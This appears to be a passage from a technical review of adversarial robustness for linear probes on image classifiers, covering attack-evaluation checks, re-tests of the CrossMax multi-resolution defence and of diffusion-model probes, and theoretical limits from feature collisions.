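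The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random guessing then does nearly as well, the attack's success is not evidence that it is effective, and it fails the test.

In eleven of thirteen published defences, the original evaluation failed the test. Sarkar and colleagues reported 60.15% accuracy for their defence, but the attack they used scored only 4% on the test. This happened because one layer kept updating its statistics during the attack, so the attack was optimising against a changing classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layer and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 100%, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less. A similar mistake could occur with a probe if the experimenter leaves the supposedly frozen network in training mode.

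In one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed the test, the attack moved images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because the new classifier is always correct before the attack. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence, as four of the improved attacks did. Any adversarial examples it finds are valid, but a stronger attack would probably find more.

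If the probe is a tamper detector, passing this test isn't enough, because the attack might succeed while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore require the attack to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the outer copies are images that the detector accepts, and the attack has to find an accepted image labelled 1. In the inverted version, it has to find an image labelled 1 that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail one of them. The original attack on one detector scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that also matched the features of an unaltered image scored 99%, and reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

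### AutoAttack and random classifiers

AutoAttack runs several attacks with standard settings, which removes many opportunities for mistakes. Its four parts are:

- AutoPGD with cross-entropy.
- AutoPGD with the difference of logits ratio, aimed at chosen wrong classes.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, or FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into a wrong class.
- Square, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps changes that help.

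AutoPGD's two losses can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Pintor and colleagues found that AutoPGD with cross-entropy left the distilled network 99% accurate, while the logit ratio reduced its accuracy to 0%. On a classifier with a built-in detector, cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 3% and the logit ratio only to 68%. But both losses failed on k-Winners-Take-All, where the better one left accuracy at 28% and the attack designed for that defence reduced it to 9%. The package also needs changes to run on a two-class probe because of the logit ratio.

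Attacks fail more seriously against randomized classifiers. Boytsov and colleagues built an ensemble of three adversarially trained classifiers, each with its own front end, that picks one at random for each query. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it was 94.4% accurate without an attack. AutoAttack's gradient attacks, with averaging over random draws, lowered accuracy to 92.4%, and adding the Square attack lowered it to 90.8%. Adversarial images generated without the front ends lowered it to 18.2%.

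Square was much more effective against a single classifier with a front end, reducing its accuracy to 41.0%. The ensemble's scores change from one query to the next, so a random search can't easily detect whether its last change helped. Averaging doesn't make the gradient attacks effective, because each classifier's gradient is misleading even without the randomness.

AutoAttack failed because the defense combined randomness with masked gradients. Randomness alone wasn't enough. Against random ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, AutoAttack left 29% to 47% accuracy, slightly less than the members' average under separate PGD attacks. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random classifier, but Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss. The version recommended in the warning uses 20 draws per step and leaves out Square, the part of AutoAttack most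 likely to reveal masking.

RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness at inference. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that adaptive attacks often break such defences and that evaluating them takes more care and computation. RobustBench also excludes defences that run an optimisation at inference, for the same reasons.

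Random noise can inflate the robustness figures of probes on frozen diffusion models, which add the noise to an image before computing its activations. One such probe had a reported accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack, but Huang and colleagues reduced it to 17.3% by averaging gradients over the noise. They fixed the noise when attacking their own linear probe on a diffusion model. This makes the probe deterministic, so the ordinary checks apply, but the resulting figure describes only the fixed-noise version.

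## What happened when claims of robust probes were re-tested?

Researchers have re-tested two published claims about robust probes with stronger attacks than the original evaluations used, and in both cases most of the reported robustness disappeared. One claim was about the defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built from the probes of a ResNet152. The other was about probes on frozen diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. Both systems add random noise to an image before classifying it.

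Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented their defence as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255. The leading RobustBench models they compared it with scored 73.71% and 42.67%. Unlike the new defence, those models had undergone adversarial training.

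### Noisy inputs and a probe at every layer

The defence starts by changing the input. For each 32 × 32 image, the program does the following:

1. It makes smaller copies of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels and enlarges them back to 32 × 32.
2. It adds random noise to all four versions, shifts each by up to three pixels, and makes small random changes to contrast and colour.
3. It stacks the four versions into a single input with 12 colour channels instead of 3.

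Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a pretrained ResNet152 a new first layer that accepts 12 channels, then fine-tuned the whole network on these stacks. They took the idea from human vision, where the eye constantly makes small movements and sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. They trained with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on that scale, so the noise in a typical pixel is several times larger than anything the attacker may add.

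They then froze the network and trained a linear probe at each layer. Their layer experiments had suggested that an attack on one group of layers leaves the predictions from other layers mostly correct, so they expected that an attacker would have to change the predictions from many layers at once to change the combined prediction.

### How CrossMax combines the probes

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax so that one badly fooled probe can't decide the answer, as it can in an average. They took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extreme bid does not set the price. CrossMax has three steps:

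1. For each probe, subtract its highest score from all of its scores. Its favourite class now has 0 and every other class has a negative value.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any probe gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest value among the probes. The class with the highest result is the answer.

In this example, four probes classify a picture of a cat, and an attacker has caused the last one to give "car" a score of 30.

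| Probe | Scores for cat, dog, car | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 0 | 0, −3, −6 | 0, −2, −6 |
| 3 | 7, 2, 0 | 0, −5, −7 | 0, −4, −7 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 30 | −28, −29, 0 | −28, −28, 0 |

The average scores are 4.75 for cat, 2.25 for dog and 7.75 for car, so averaging wrongly picks car. CrossMax correctly picks cat, whose third-highest value after step 2 is 0, compared with −4 for dog and −6 for car.

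Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried the rule on ten separately trained ResNet18 networks with ordinary inputs, taking the median instead of the third-highest value. They used the same ten networks throughout, changed only the combining rule, and attacked each version with AutoPGD at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 22% with both subtraction steps in order, 4% with only the first step or neither, and 0% with only the second step or both in reverse order.

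That result may mean that the rule forces the attacker to fool more networks at once, which would be real robustness, or that it gives AutoPGD a misleading gradient. The formula makes the second explanation plausible. After step 2, a class's final value is its third-highest value minus its highest. For dog in the example, this is −5 − (−1) = −4. An attacker can raise that number by making probe 3 more favourable to "dog" or probe 1 less favourable to it. The gradient combines both changes, so AutoPGD partly pushes probe 1 away from "dog", although that probe is the closest to answering "dog".

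The correct class causes a different problem. Three probes rank "cat" first, so step 1 sets their values for it to 0, and those values stay at 0 under any sufficiently small change to the image. The final value for "cat" is then also constant, so its gradient is zero. The attacker gets no information about how to reduce these probes' confidence in "cat" until at least one of them ranks another class first. An average of the original scores has neither problem, because every probe contributes to it and a higher score for a class always raises that class's average.

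### Where the 72% came from

The headline figures are for the largest version of the defence, which combined the probes of three separately trained networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested smaller versions, all with the noisy multi-resolution input. They used the version of AutoAttack designed for random classifiers. The table gives each version's reported robust accuracy, followed in brackets by the lower accuracy recorded after the second of AutoAttack's two attacks.

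| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, final output only | 41.44% (21.88%) | 25.00% (13.28%) |
| One network, all its probes | 53.12% (43.75%) | 46.29% (30.08%) |
| Three checkpoints of one network | 67.97% (59.38%) | 47.66% (37.50%) |
| Three networks, all their probes | 71.88% (68.75%) | 48.16% (37.32%) |

Adding probes to a single network raised its reported accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. But combining copies of the network saved after each of its last three rounds of training, without giving each copy its own probes, gave almost the same result as the full defence, with a difference of 5 images out of 128 on CIFAR-10. Even before any re-test, the headline figures are weak evidence about probes, because the noisy inputs and the use of several networks could account for most of them.

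The 71.88% figure comes from only 128 images, so its 95% margin of error is about ±8 points, too wide to show where the defence ranked among the leading models.

The bracketed figures are lower, probably because the classifier is random. Fort and Lakshminarayanan say they obtained the reported accuracy by feeding the attacked images back into the network. An image that fooled the classifier during the attack may be classified correctly the next time, when the noise is different. The choice of figure matters on CIFAR-100, where the reported 48.16% beats the leading model's 42.67% but the bracketed 37.32% does not. The bracketed figure may be too low, since an attack that tries many images will sometimes succeed only because of the random noise. Averaging over repeated runs on each final image avoids this problem, but neither the average nor the bracketed figure accounts for adversarial images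 that the attack never found.

### The original case against gradient masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered whether their rule was hiding the gradient. On a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, they replaced the ranked value in step 3 with a mean and attacked the changed classifier. Its accuracy under attack was 39.06%, compared with 57.81% for the original. They argued that if the rule had been accidentally hiding the gradient, removing the ranking would have reduced robustness more severely.

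This check can detect masking by the ranking step, but not by the random inputs or the two subtraction steps, which both versions share. If those weakened the attack, both figures were too high. A better use of the mean is to make adversarial images against it and then test them on the original classifier, because any image that fools the original directly lowers its figure.

The same results also show how uncertain the figures were. With a mean in step 3, Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured a robust accuracy of 40.62% without either subtraction and 48.44% with the first. But the first subtraction lowers every class's mean by the same amount, so it can't change any answer, and the true robust accuracies are equal. The 8-point difference presumably comes from the random noise and small sample.

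Fort and Lakshminarayanan also offered visual evidence. When they let an attack change pixels by up to 128/255, the altered images looked like the target class. For example, a pear became two apples, and a white cloud became snow on a mountain. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce patterns that look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that look meaningful to people. The pictures do suggest that the network had learned features that people recognise. However, they don't rule out a much smaller change that looks like noise and also fools the network, and robustness at 8/255 depends on whether such a change exists within that limit.

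### The re-test

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024). In February 2025 they corrected an error and renamed the paper *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The corrected results, given here, apply to the demonstration model that Fort had released publicly, not to the larger version with 72% accuracy. The demonstration model was 61.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which is the baseline for the re-test.

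Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the attack worked on this kind of classifier. They used a test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, which plants adversarial examples for the attack to find. The attack found only 60% of them, far below the 95% needed to pass.

They then replaced CrossMax with a mean of the probes' scores, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the defence with CrossMax restored. This is a transfer attack, but the surrogate shares the defence's network and probes and differs mainly in the step that was blocking the gradient. They also averaged each gradient over many random draws.

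As they strengthened the attack, the demonstration model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell in four stages:

| Result | Robust accuracy | Further drop |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | – |
| First stage | 54.0% | 7.8 points |
| Second stage | 32.6% | 21.4 points |
| Third stage | 27.5% | 5.1 points |
| Fourth stage | 11.3% | 16.2 points |

The second and fourth stages account for about three-quarters of the total drop. But the size of each drop depends on the order of the improvements, because one may do little until another has removed an obstacle. For example, averaging over more draws doesn't help when the gradient is zero on every draw, but it may help a lot once a mean has replaced CrossMax. An experimenter who stopped at any intermediate stage could have mistaken that figure for the final answer.

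On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.8%. Combining the best results of two attacks lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. This is some evidence that the attacks were no longer missing many easy cases, although two attacks with similar weaknesses could miss the same images.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, 2024) likewise found that attackers fooled image probes at far more layers once they took the probes into account.

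### The budget error and Fort's reply

The first version of the re-test reported accuracies close to zero because of the budget error that Fort later found. Before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, got different results and then read the original program. He described the error in January 2025 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), tracing it to the program's repeated rounds of PGD, each of which started from the previous round's output.

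Each round kept its changes within the limit relative to the image it started from, so the code for a single round looked correct, but the changes added up across rounds. When Fort ran the program, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. The default was 20 rounds, which allowed changes of up to 160/255, or twenty times the limit. He reproduces one image in which the largest change had reached 83/255, and it is obviously damaged.

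No classifier can do better than chance at budgets of 128/255 or more, so the near-zero accuracies in the first version did not measure robustness at 8/255. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with Fort's assessment the day he received it, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called the error an "unfortunate mistake".

Fort also ran his own adaptive attacks within the correct budget. He used a larger version of the defence, with probes on all 54 layers of the ResNet152, and measured an accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a result he calls preliminary. Zhang and colleagues found a lower accuracy, 13.8%, for the demonstration model, using a different attack. The larger model may be more robust, or Fort's attack may have been weaker. Running the same attack on both models would help separate these explanations.

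Fort also objects to what counts as an error. The usual threat model assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the defence and asked them to choose the class of each from a short list. The attacks had changed the network's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other, and most of the audience chose the same wrong answers. He reports that successful attacks on the defence often fooled people too, and argues that such cases should not automatically count against a classifier.

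If an attack has turned a picture of a house into a picture of a road, "road" is a reasonable answer. But two chosen images aren't enough to tell how many of the successful attacks were like this, so they can't be used to correct the 13.8%. The CIFAR images are also only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. A proper test would show people a random sample of attacked images alongside the unaltered versions, and make the same allowance for the comparison classifiers. The observation is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their results as a reason to doubt that people are vulnerable to adversarial images at all.

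In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and replaced the near-zero figures with 11.3% and 13.8%. They maintained that gradient masking had affected the original evaluation and that an attack within the budget removes most of the reported robustness. Fort showed that the first re-test had exaggerated the defence's weakness, but this is compatible with their conclusion, because the corrected attack still succeeds on most of the images where AutoAttack had failed.

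### Probes on frozen diffusion models

A diffusion model has to represent what an image shows in order to remove noise well, and a probe can use those representations to classify the image. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) proposed this in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* as a way to get robust classifiers with little compute. They froze a diffusion model trained without labels and trained only a small classifier, called a head, on the activations of one of the model's blocks.

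Before computing the activations, they add noise to the image x_0:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · noise

As the timestep t increases, a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so the model gets less of the image and more noise. Yagoda and colleagues tried two kinds of head: a linear layer, which is an ordinary linear probe, and a more elaborate attention layer. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, all for activations from block 8.

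| Head | Timestep | Clean | Single step | 20-step PGD | AutoPGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 50 | 81.00% | 47.52% | 34.05% | 33.40% | 46.00% |
| Attention | 90 | 73.00% | 47.98% | 39.43% | 44.38% | 56.00% |
| Linear | 10 | 81.00% | 72.38% | 60.64% | 59.55% | 4.00% |
| Linear | 30 | 77.00% | 64.94% | 49.19% | 40.93% | 5.00% |

The two linear heads do well against 20-step PGD, but AutoAttack reduces their accuracy to 5% or less, so the original evaluation already contained strong evidence that these linear probes were not robust. The claim of robustness was based mainly on the attention heads.

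There is also reason to doubt the attention heads' results. AutoAttack includes AutoPGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under AutoPGD on the same images. But the first attention head's accuracy is 46.00% under AutoAttack and 33.40% under AutoPGD. The random noise may have caused the discrepancy, or the two attacks may have had different settings or test images. All the AutoAttack figures are whole percentages, which would fit a test on only 100 images. Whatever the cause, the head's robust accuracy was probably well below 46%, because AutoPGD lowered it further than AutoAttack did.

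A ten-step PGD attack also gave odd results. It left every diffusion-based head near its clean accuracy, although a single-step attack lowered accuracy much more. It also left an ordinary image classifier at 52.04% accuracy, while the 20-step version reduced it to 0.27%. The ten-step settings were therefore probably unsuitable. Yagoda and colleagues' main ImageNet result, 46.3% accuracy with a linear head, also comes from a ten-step PGD attack, so it needs a stronger test.

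In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one probe, the attention head at timestep 50, to 17.3% by averaging gradients over the noise. Their attack was simple, so a more thorough search might reduce the accuracy further.

The noise could also explain why accuracy under attack rose with the timestep in a separate set of Yagoda and colleagues' original tests. Attention heads on block 8 had 2% accuracy under 20-step PGD at timestep 10, 25% at timestep 30 and 39% at timestep 90, while clean accuracy fell from 88% to 73%. The greater noise at later timesteps may produce real robustness by masking the attacker's changes, but it also makes each gradient less reliable, which weakens an attack that doesn't average gradients. Repeating these tests with averaged gradients would show how much of the increase is real.

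### How much was inflation

The stronger attack in each re-test found adversarial images that the first had missed. Apart from sampling error, the original accuracy therefore overstated robustness by at least the difference between the two accuracies, and the true robustness is at most the re-tested accuracy. All the figures are for a perturbation budget of 8/255 except those for the diffusion model, which compare two evaluations of the same head.

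| Classifier | Under AutoAttack | After the re-test | Inflation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration model, CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 11.3% | 50.5 points |
| Demonstration model, CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.8% | 34.1 points |
| Attention head on a diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 46.0% | 17.3% | 28.7 points |

At least 82% of the first figure was inflation, 71% of the second and 62% of the third. The remaining accuracies are all higher than the roughly 0% that an ordinary network has under PGD at 8/255, but they are only upper bounds.

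Even if the remaining 11.3% is real, it may not come from the probes. The demonstration model combines noise, several resolutions and a set of probes, and any of them could contribute. Running the corrected attack on the same network with only its final output would test whether the probes matter. If the network still kept about 11%, the probes would have added nothing at this budget.

The clearest evidence that some robustness remains comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained a linear probe on a frozen diffusion model for CIFAR-10, using fixed rather than random noise. They compared its accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one over a range of attack budgets. The probe was more robust than the ordinary classifier at small budgets, but it was not competitive with the adversarially trained model at larger ones. They concluded that diffusion features still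 need robust training.

Huang and colleagues also found that an attack moved the diffusion model's activations less than those of an ordinary classifier. PGD's changes to the image contained less fine, high-frequency detail, as they do for adversarially trained models. Learning to remove noise may make a network rely less on such detail.

This result supports a narrower claim than the one about probes and their own networks, because a diffusion model trained without labels has no class output to compare with the probe's. The comparison is instead with a separate, differently trained classifier, and the probe's advantage most likely comes from how the layers beneath it were trained.

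## How robust can any probe on a given layer be?

Both re-tests measured particular readouts, and a better readout of the same activations might have been more robust. The layer limits how robust any readout can be, because a readout can use only the information in the activations.

If r is the part of the network above layer l, the network's answer is f(x) = r(h_l(x)), so r is also a readout of that layer. The layer's ceiling is the highest robust accuracy that any function of h_l(x) could achieve. Since r is one of those functions, the ceiling is at least as high as the network's robust accuracy.

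The maximum robustness of any probe on a layer can't increase with depth. Any probe on layer l+1 can be turned into a probe on layer l by first computing layer l+1, so the most robust probe on layer l is at least as robust as the most robust probe on layer l+1. The accuracy of linear probes, by contrast, tends to increase with depth, as Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50.

The argument requires everything above layer l to depend on h_l(x) alone. If a shortcut connection carries information around the layer, or if the experimenter averages the activations over the image before training the probe, the later layers can use information that the probe doesn't receive. The network may then be more robust than any probe that lacks this information.

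In principle, a probe can therefore be more robust than its network, and at an early layer it can be much more robust. Suppose the first layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network loses no information about the image. A readout could reconstruct the image from the activations and pass it to one of the leading RobustBench models. It would give the same outputs as that model, so it would be exactly as robust, and far more robust than the ordinary network. But this readout contains an entire adversarially trained network, and the frozen layer contributes nothing to its robustness.

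A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so even the best one may fall far short of the layer's upper limit on robustness. On the last hidden layer, however, the best linear probe is at least as robust as the network, because the network's own final step is linear. Ordinary training may not find that probe.

### Collisions

A layer lowers the maximum robustness of any probe on it when it gives different images the same activations. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, each within the budget, so that both produce identical activations at layer l. This is called a collision, and it forces every probe on that layer to give both altered pictures the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

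Collisions cap the robust accuracy of every readout of the layer. If 1,000 test images include 300 colliding pairs, and no image is in more than one pair, any readout makes at least 300 errors under attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 70%. This count only works if the pairs don't share images. If a single cat collides with 300 different dogs, a readout can get all the dogs right by misclassifying only the cat, so the cap is 99.9%.

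Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, proved that when an attacker can make two images of different classes identical, a classifier's probabilities of getting them right under attack add up to at most 1. Answering at random therefore doesn't improve expected accuracy on the pair. The same reasoning applies when the attacker can make the two images' activations identical, and it also limits how low the cross-entropy loss can go. If a colliding pair shares no image with another pair, a readout minimizes its average loss on the pair by giving each class a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each image. With 600 such images and 400 others classified perfectly, the lowest average loss any readout can reach is about 0.42.

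If the experimenter misses some collisions, the cap is looser than it could be but still valid, because each collision found is real. The cap applies to every probe on the layer, including those that nobody has trained yet, whereas an attack on a single probe gives an upper bound only for that probe.

### Finding the smallest budget for a collision

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, turned this idea into a measurement. For two images u and v of different classes, they look for the smallest budget at which a collision exists:

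ε*(u, v) = the minimum, over all altered images u' and v' with h_l(u') = h_l(v'), of the larger of the two distances ‖u' − u‖ and ‖v' − v‖.

One of their examples has two input values and a layer that applies a ReLU to each, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The images are (1, 4) and (9, −5). If the attacker moves the first to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), both have the activations (4, 0), and each has moved a Euclidean distance of 5. Without the ReLU, the attacker would have to make the images themselves identical, and the shortest equal moves that do this take both to their midpoint, a distance of about 6.02 each. The attacker can move the images less with the ReLU because it maps both 0 and −5 to 0, so the second values don't have to match.

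The midpoint also gives the search a starting point, because two identical images always have identical activations. For a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, the search then has three steps:

1. Fix which ReLUs are on and which are off. Within this pattern the network is linear, so a standard solver can find the smallest budget exactly.
2. Check whether switching some ReLUs would allow a smaller budget. If so, switch them and solve again.
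3. Stop when no switch helps.

The search always ends, but it may stop at a budget that is only a local minimum. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a modified AutoPGD, which was far less effective at finding collisions. Relying on PGD would therefore undercount collisions and set the cap too high.

They applied the method to two-class problems made from handwritten digits and from small pictures of clothing. The main network was fully connected, with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units. On the digits, the minimum loss for any readout jumped after the first linear layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 300 numbers. The first ReLU raised it much further, the second linear layer added little, and the second ReLU had a measurable effect, mainly in the network without adversarial training. Halving or quartering the layers' width made the features less robust. Adversarial training made them more robust,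 but larger training budgets brought smaller gains and sometimes made a layer worse.

The results cover Euclidean budgets from 2 to 6. In Sitawarin and Wagner's tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of only 1.40 to fool the ordinary digit classifier. The networks and tasks differ, but it seems likely that ordinary networks usually fail at changes much smaller than those at which their layers make failure unavoidable.

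*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* (Gao et al., 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion through a different analysis. It finds that a network that compresses its features can have as little as 1/√d of the robustness of the best possible classifier, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55. If compression is the cause, a readout placed before it would have more information available, although a simple readout might not be able to use it.

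### Layers wider than the input

The method has a serious limitation for the image networks that most probe studies use. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the first linear layer of a convolutional network didn't raise the minimum loss at all. That layer computes 20 feature maps from a single-channel image, so it has many more activations than the image has pixels and can give different images different activations. Without new collisions, the cap is the same as for the images themselves.

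Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, explain that any layer that keeps all images distinct counts as perfectly robust under this definition, because later layers could undo whatever it did. Intermediate layers of convolutional networks are generally much larger than the input, so the method gives no information about how much each contributes to the network's fragility. To address this, they multiply the activations by a random matrix with fewer rows than columns and look for collisions in the resulting shorter list. They report that this gives non-trivial information about how well these layers' features suit robust classification.

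A toy layer that takes two numbers, s and n, and outputs s and 100n shows why compression helps the attacker. Only s matters for the class. One image has s = 1, the other has s = −1, and both have n = 0. The layer loses no information, so a collision requires the attacker to change s by 1 in each image. If the random compression adds the two outputs, giving s + 100n, the attacker can make the sums equal by changing s and n by only about 0.01 in each image, because the layer multiplies n by 100.

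A probe that reads only the first output would still resist any change smaller than 1. The random-projection result is therefore not an upper bound on the robustness of the layer's best probe, or even of its best linear probe. A linear probe also compresses the activations, into one score per class, but training determines which directions it keeps. The random-projection result is closer to a measure of how carefully those directions must be chosen for a probe to be robust.

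### Near-collisions

Even if no two inputs produce exactly the same activations at a wide layer, an attacker may be able to make their activations very similar. The feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues does this by altering an image so that its activations approach those of an unaltered guide image from another class. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), when Sabour and colleagues converted the altered image's activations back into a picture, the result resembled the guide.

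An exact match would be a collision in which only one image has been altered. Every readout would then misclassify either the altered image or the guide, and an error on the guide would occur even without an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues allow both images to change, which makes a collision easier to reach, so matching to a fixed guide is a conservative test.

A near-match proves much less than an exact match, because an unrestricted readout can give different answers to any two distinct points, however close they are. The 70% cap in the earlier example would disappear if the 300 pairs only nearly collided. But a readout that gets both images right must change its answer somewhere between their two points, so its safety margin around at least one of them can be no wider than half the gap.

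The attacker's budget also matters. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes pairs of images that look completely different to a person but have nearly identical features in an ordinary network. Such pairs show that the features leave out or underweight much of what people see. They are evidence about robustness at 8/255 only if an attacker can make the features match by changing an image within that limit.

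### A guarantee for linear probes

For a linear probe, there is a formula for how close is close enough. If the probe prefers class y at some point in activation space, it gives the same answer everywhere within a distance of

radius = the minimum, over the other classes j, of (z_y − z_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

where z_y and z_j are the scores of the two classes and W_y and W_j are the corresponding rows of W. Suppose the probe labels the guide image "dog", the nearest rival class is 6 points behind, and the difference between the two rows has a length of 2. If no other class gives a smaller ratio, every activation within a distance of 3 gets the answer "dog". An attacker who brings a cat to within a distance of 1 of the guide has certainly fooled this probe. At a distance of 4 the formula gives no answer, and the attacker has to run the probe to find out.

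Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, use the same radius for defence. If no permitted change to an image can move its activations further than that image's radius, the probe's answer can't change. Multiplying all the probe's weights by a constant doesn't change the radius, so saturation doesn't distort it.

They tested the condition on linear probes trained on two frozen networks, one adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the share of test images that met the condition.

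| Network trained on | Probe's task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

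No attack succeeded on an image that met the condition, but many images that did not meet it also withstood the attacks. The formula assumes that the attacker can push the activations in the worst direction for the probe, but the activations often move furthest in some other direction.

The figures in the last column are also not proven. Nern and colleagues estimated the largest movement with an attack that pushes the activations as far as it can from where they started. Like any attack, it may miss a larger movement, in which case fewer images meet the condition than the column shows.

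A second result limits the average loss. For cross-entropy, the increase under attack is at most

2 × (length of the longest row of W) × (average largest movement of the activations).

For the CIFAR-10 probe on the CIFAR-100 network, this gives a limit of 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6. The measured increase was 0.74, about a twelfth of that limit. Nern and colleagues found that penalising large weights cut the longest row to 2.1 and the measured increase to 0.46. They take this as a reason to use the penalty, but shrinking a probe's scores can reduce the increase in loss without correcting any answers, so accuracy under attack is the better test.

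### Probes on adversarially trained networks

Both limits suggest that a probe's robustness depends heavily on the layers beneath it. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, found early evidence for this by retraining parts of adversarially trained networks. They divided a WideResNet into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and retrained only those on unaltered images. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 didn't fall when they retrained only the final blocks, and it rose slightly when they retrained just the last one. It dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

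The slight rise is consistent with the ceiling argument, which allows a retrained linear step at the last hidden layer to be a little more robust than the original. The rise is also small enough to be an artefact, since the new step may have had larger margins and the attack used a loss that saturates.

*Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* is consistent with the drop that followed. It used partial adversarial training to measure how much each layer contributes to robustness, and found that every layer contributes but earlier layers contribute more.

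Shafahi and colleagues then froze whole networks and trained a new final layer for a different task. On an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, the new CIFAR-10 classifier was 83.05% accurate on clean images and 0% under attack. On an adversarially trained network, it was 72.05% accurate on clean images and 17.70% under attack, although the new layer was trained only on clean images. This was well below the 45.84% accuracy under attack from full adversarial training on CIFAR-10. More robustness transferred between closely related tasks. When a network was adversarially trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, a new final layer was 25.16% accurate under attack on the same classes and 15.86% on the other half.

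Making probes more flexible did not bring them much closer to the ceiling in experiments by Shafahi and colleagues. They added hidden layers to probes on an ordinary ImageNet network, with CIFAR-100 as the task, and accuracy under PGD rose from 0% with no hidden layers to 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. The larger probes fitted their training data perfectly, so the researchers suspected saturation and switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which reduced accuracy to 0%. On an adversarially trained network, the deeper probes were about as robust under this loss as the linear one. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since training on clean images doesn't optimize a probe for robustness.

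Features that are robust for one kind of picture may not be robust for another. In Nern and colleagues' tests, an attack moved the ImageNet network's activations by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet pictures, 2.75 on Intel Image's photographs of landscapes and buildings, 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST pictures. The probes' accuracy under attack fell as this movement grew, from 85.3% on Intel Image to 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. Measuring the movement requires no labels or probe, so an experimenter can do it before choosing a network.

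### Training the probe on attacked images

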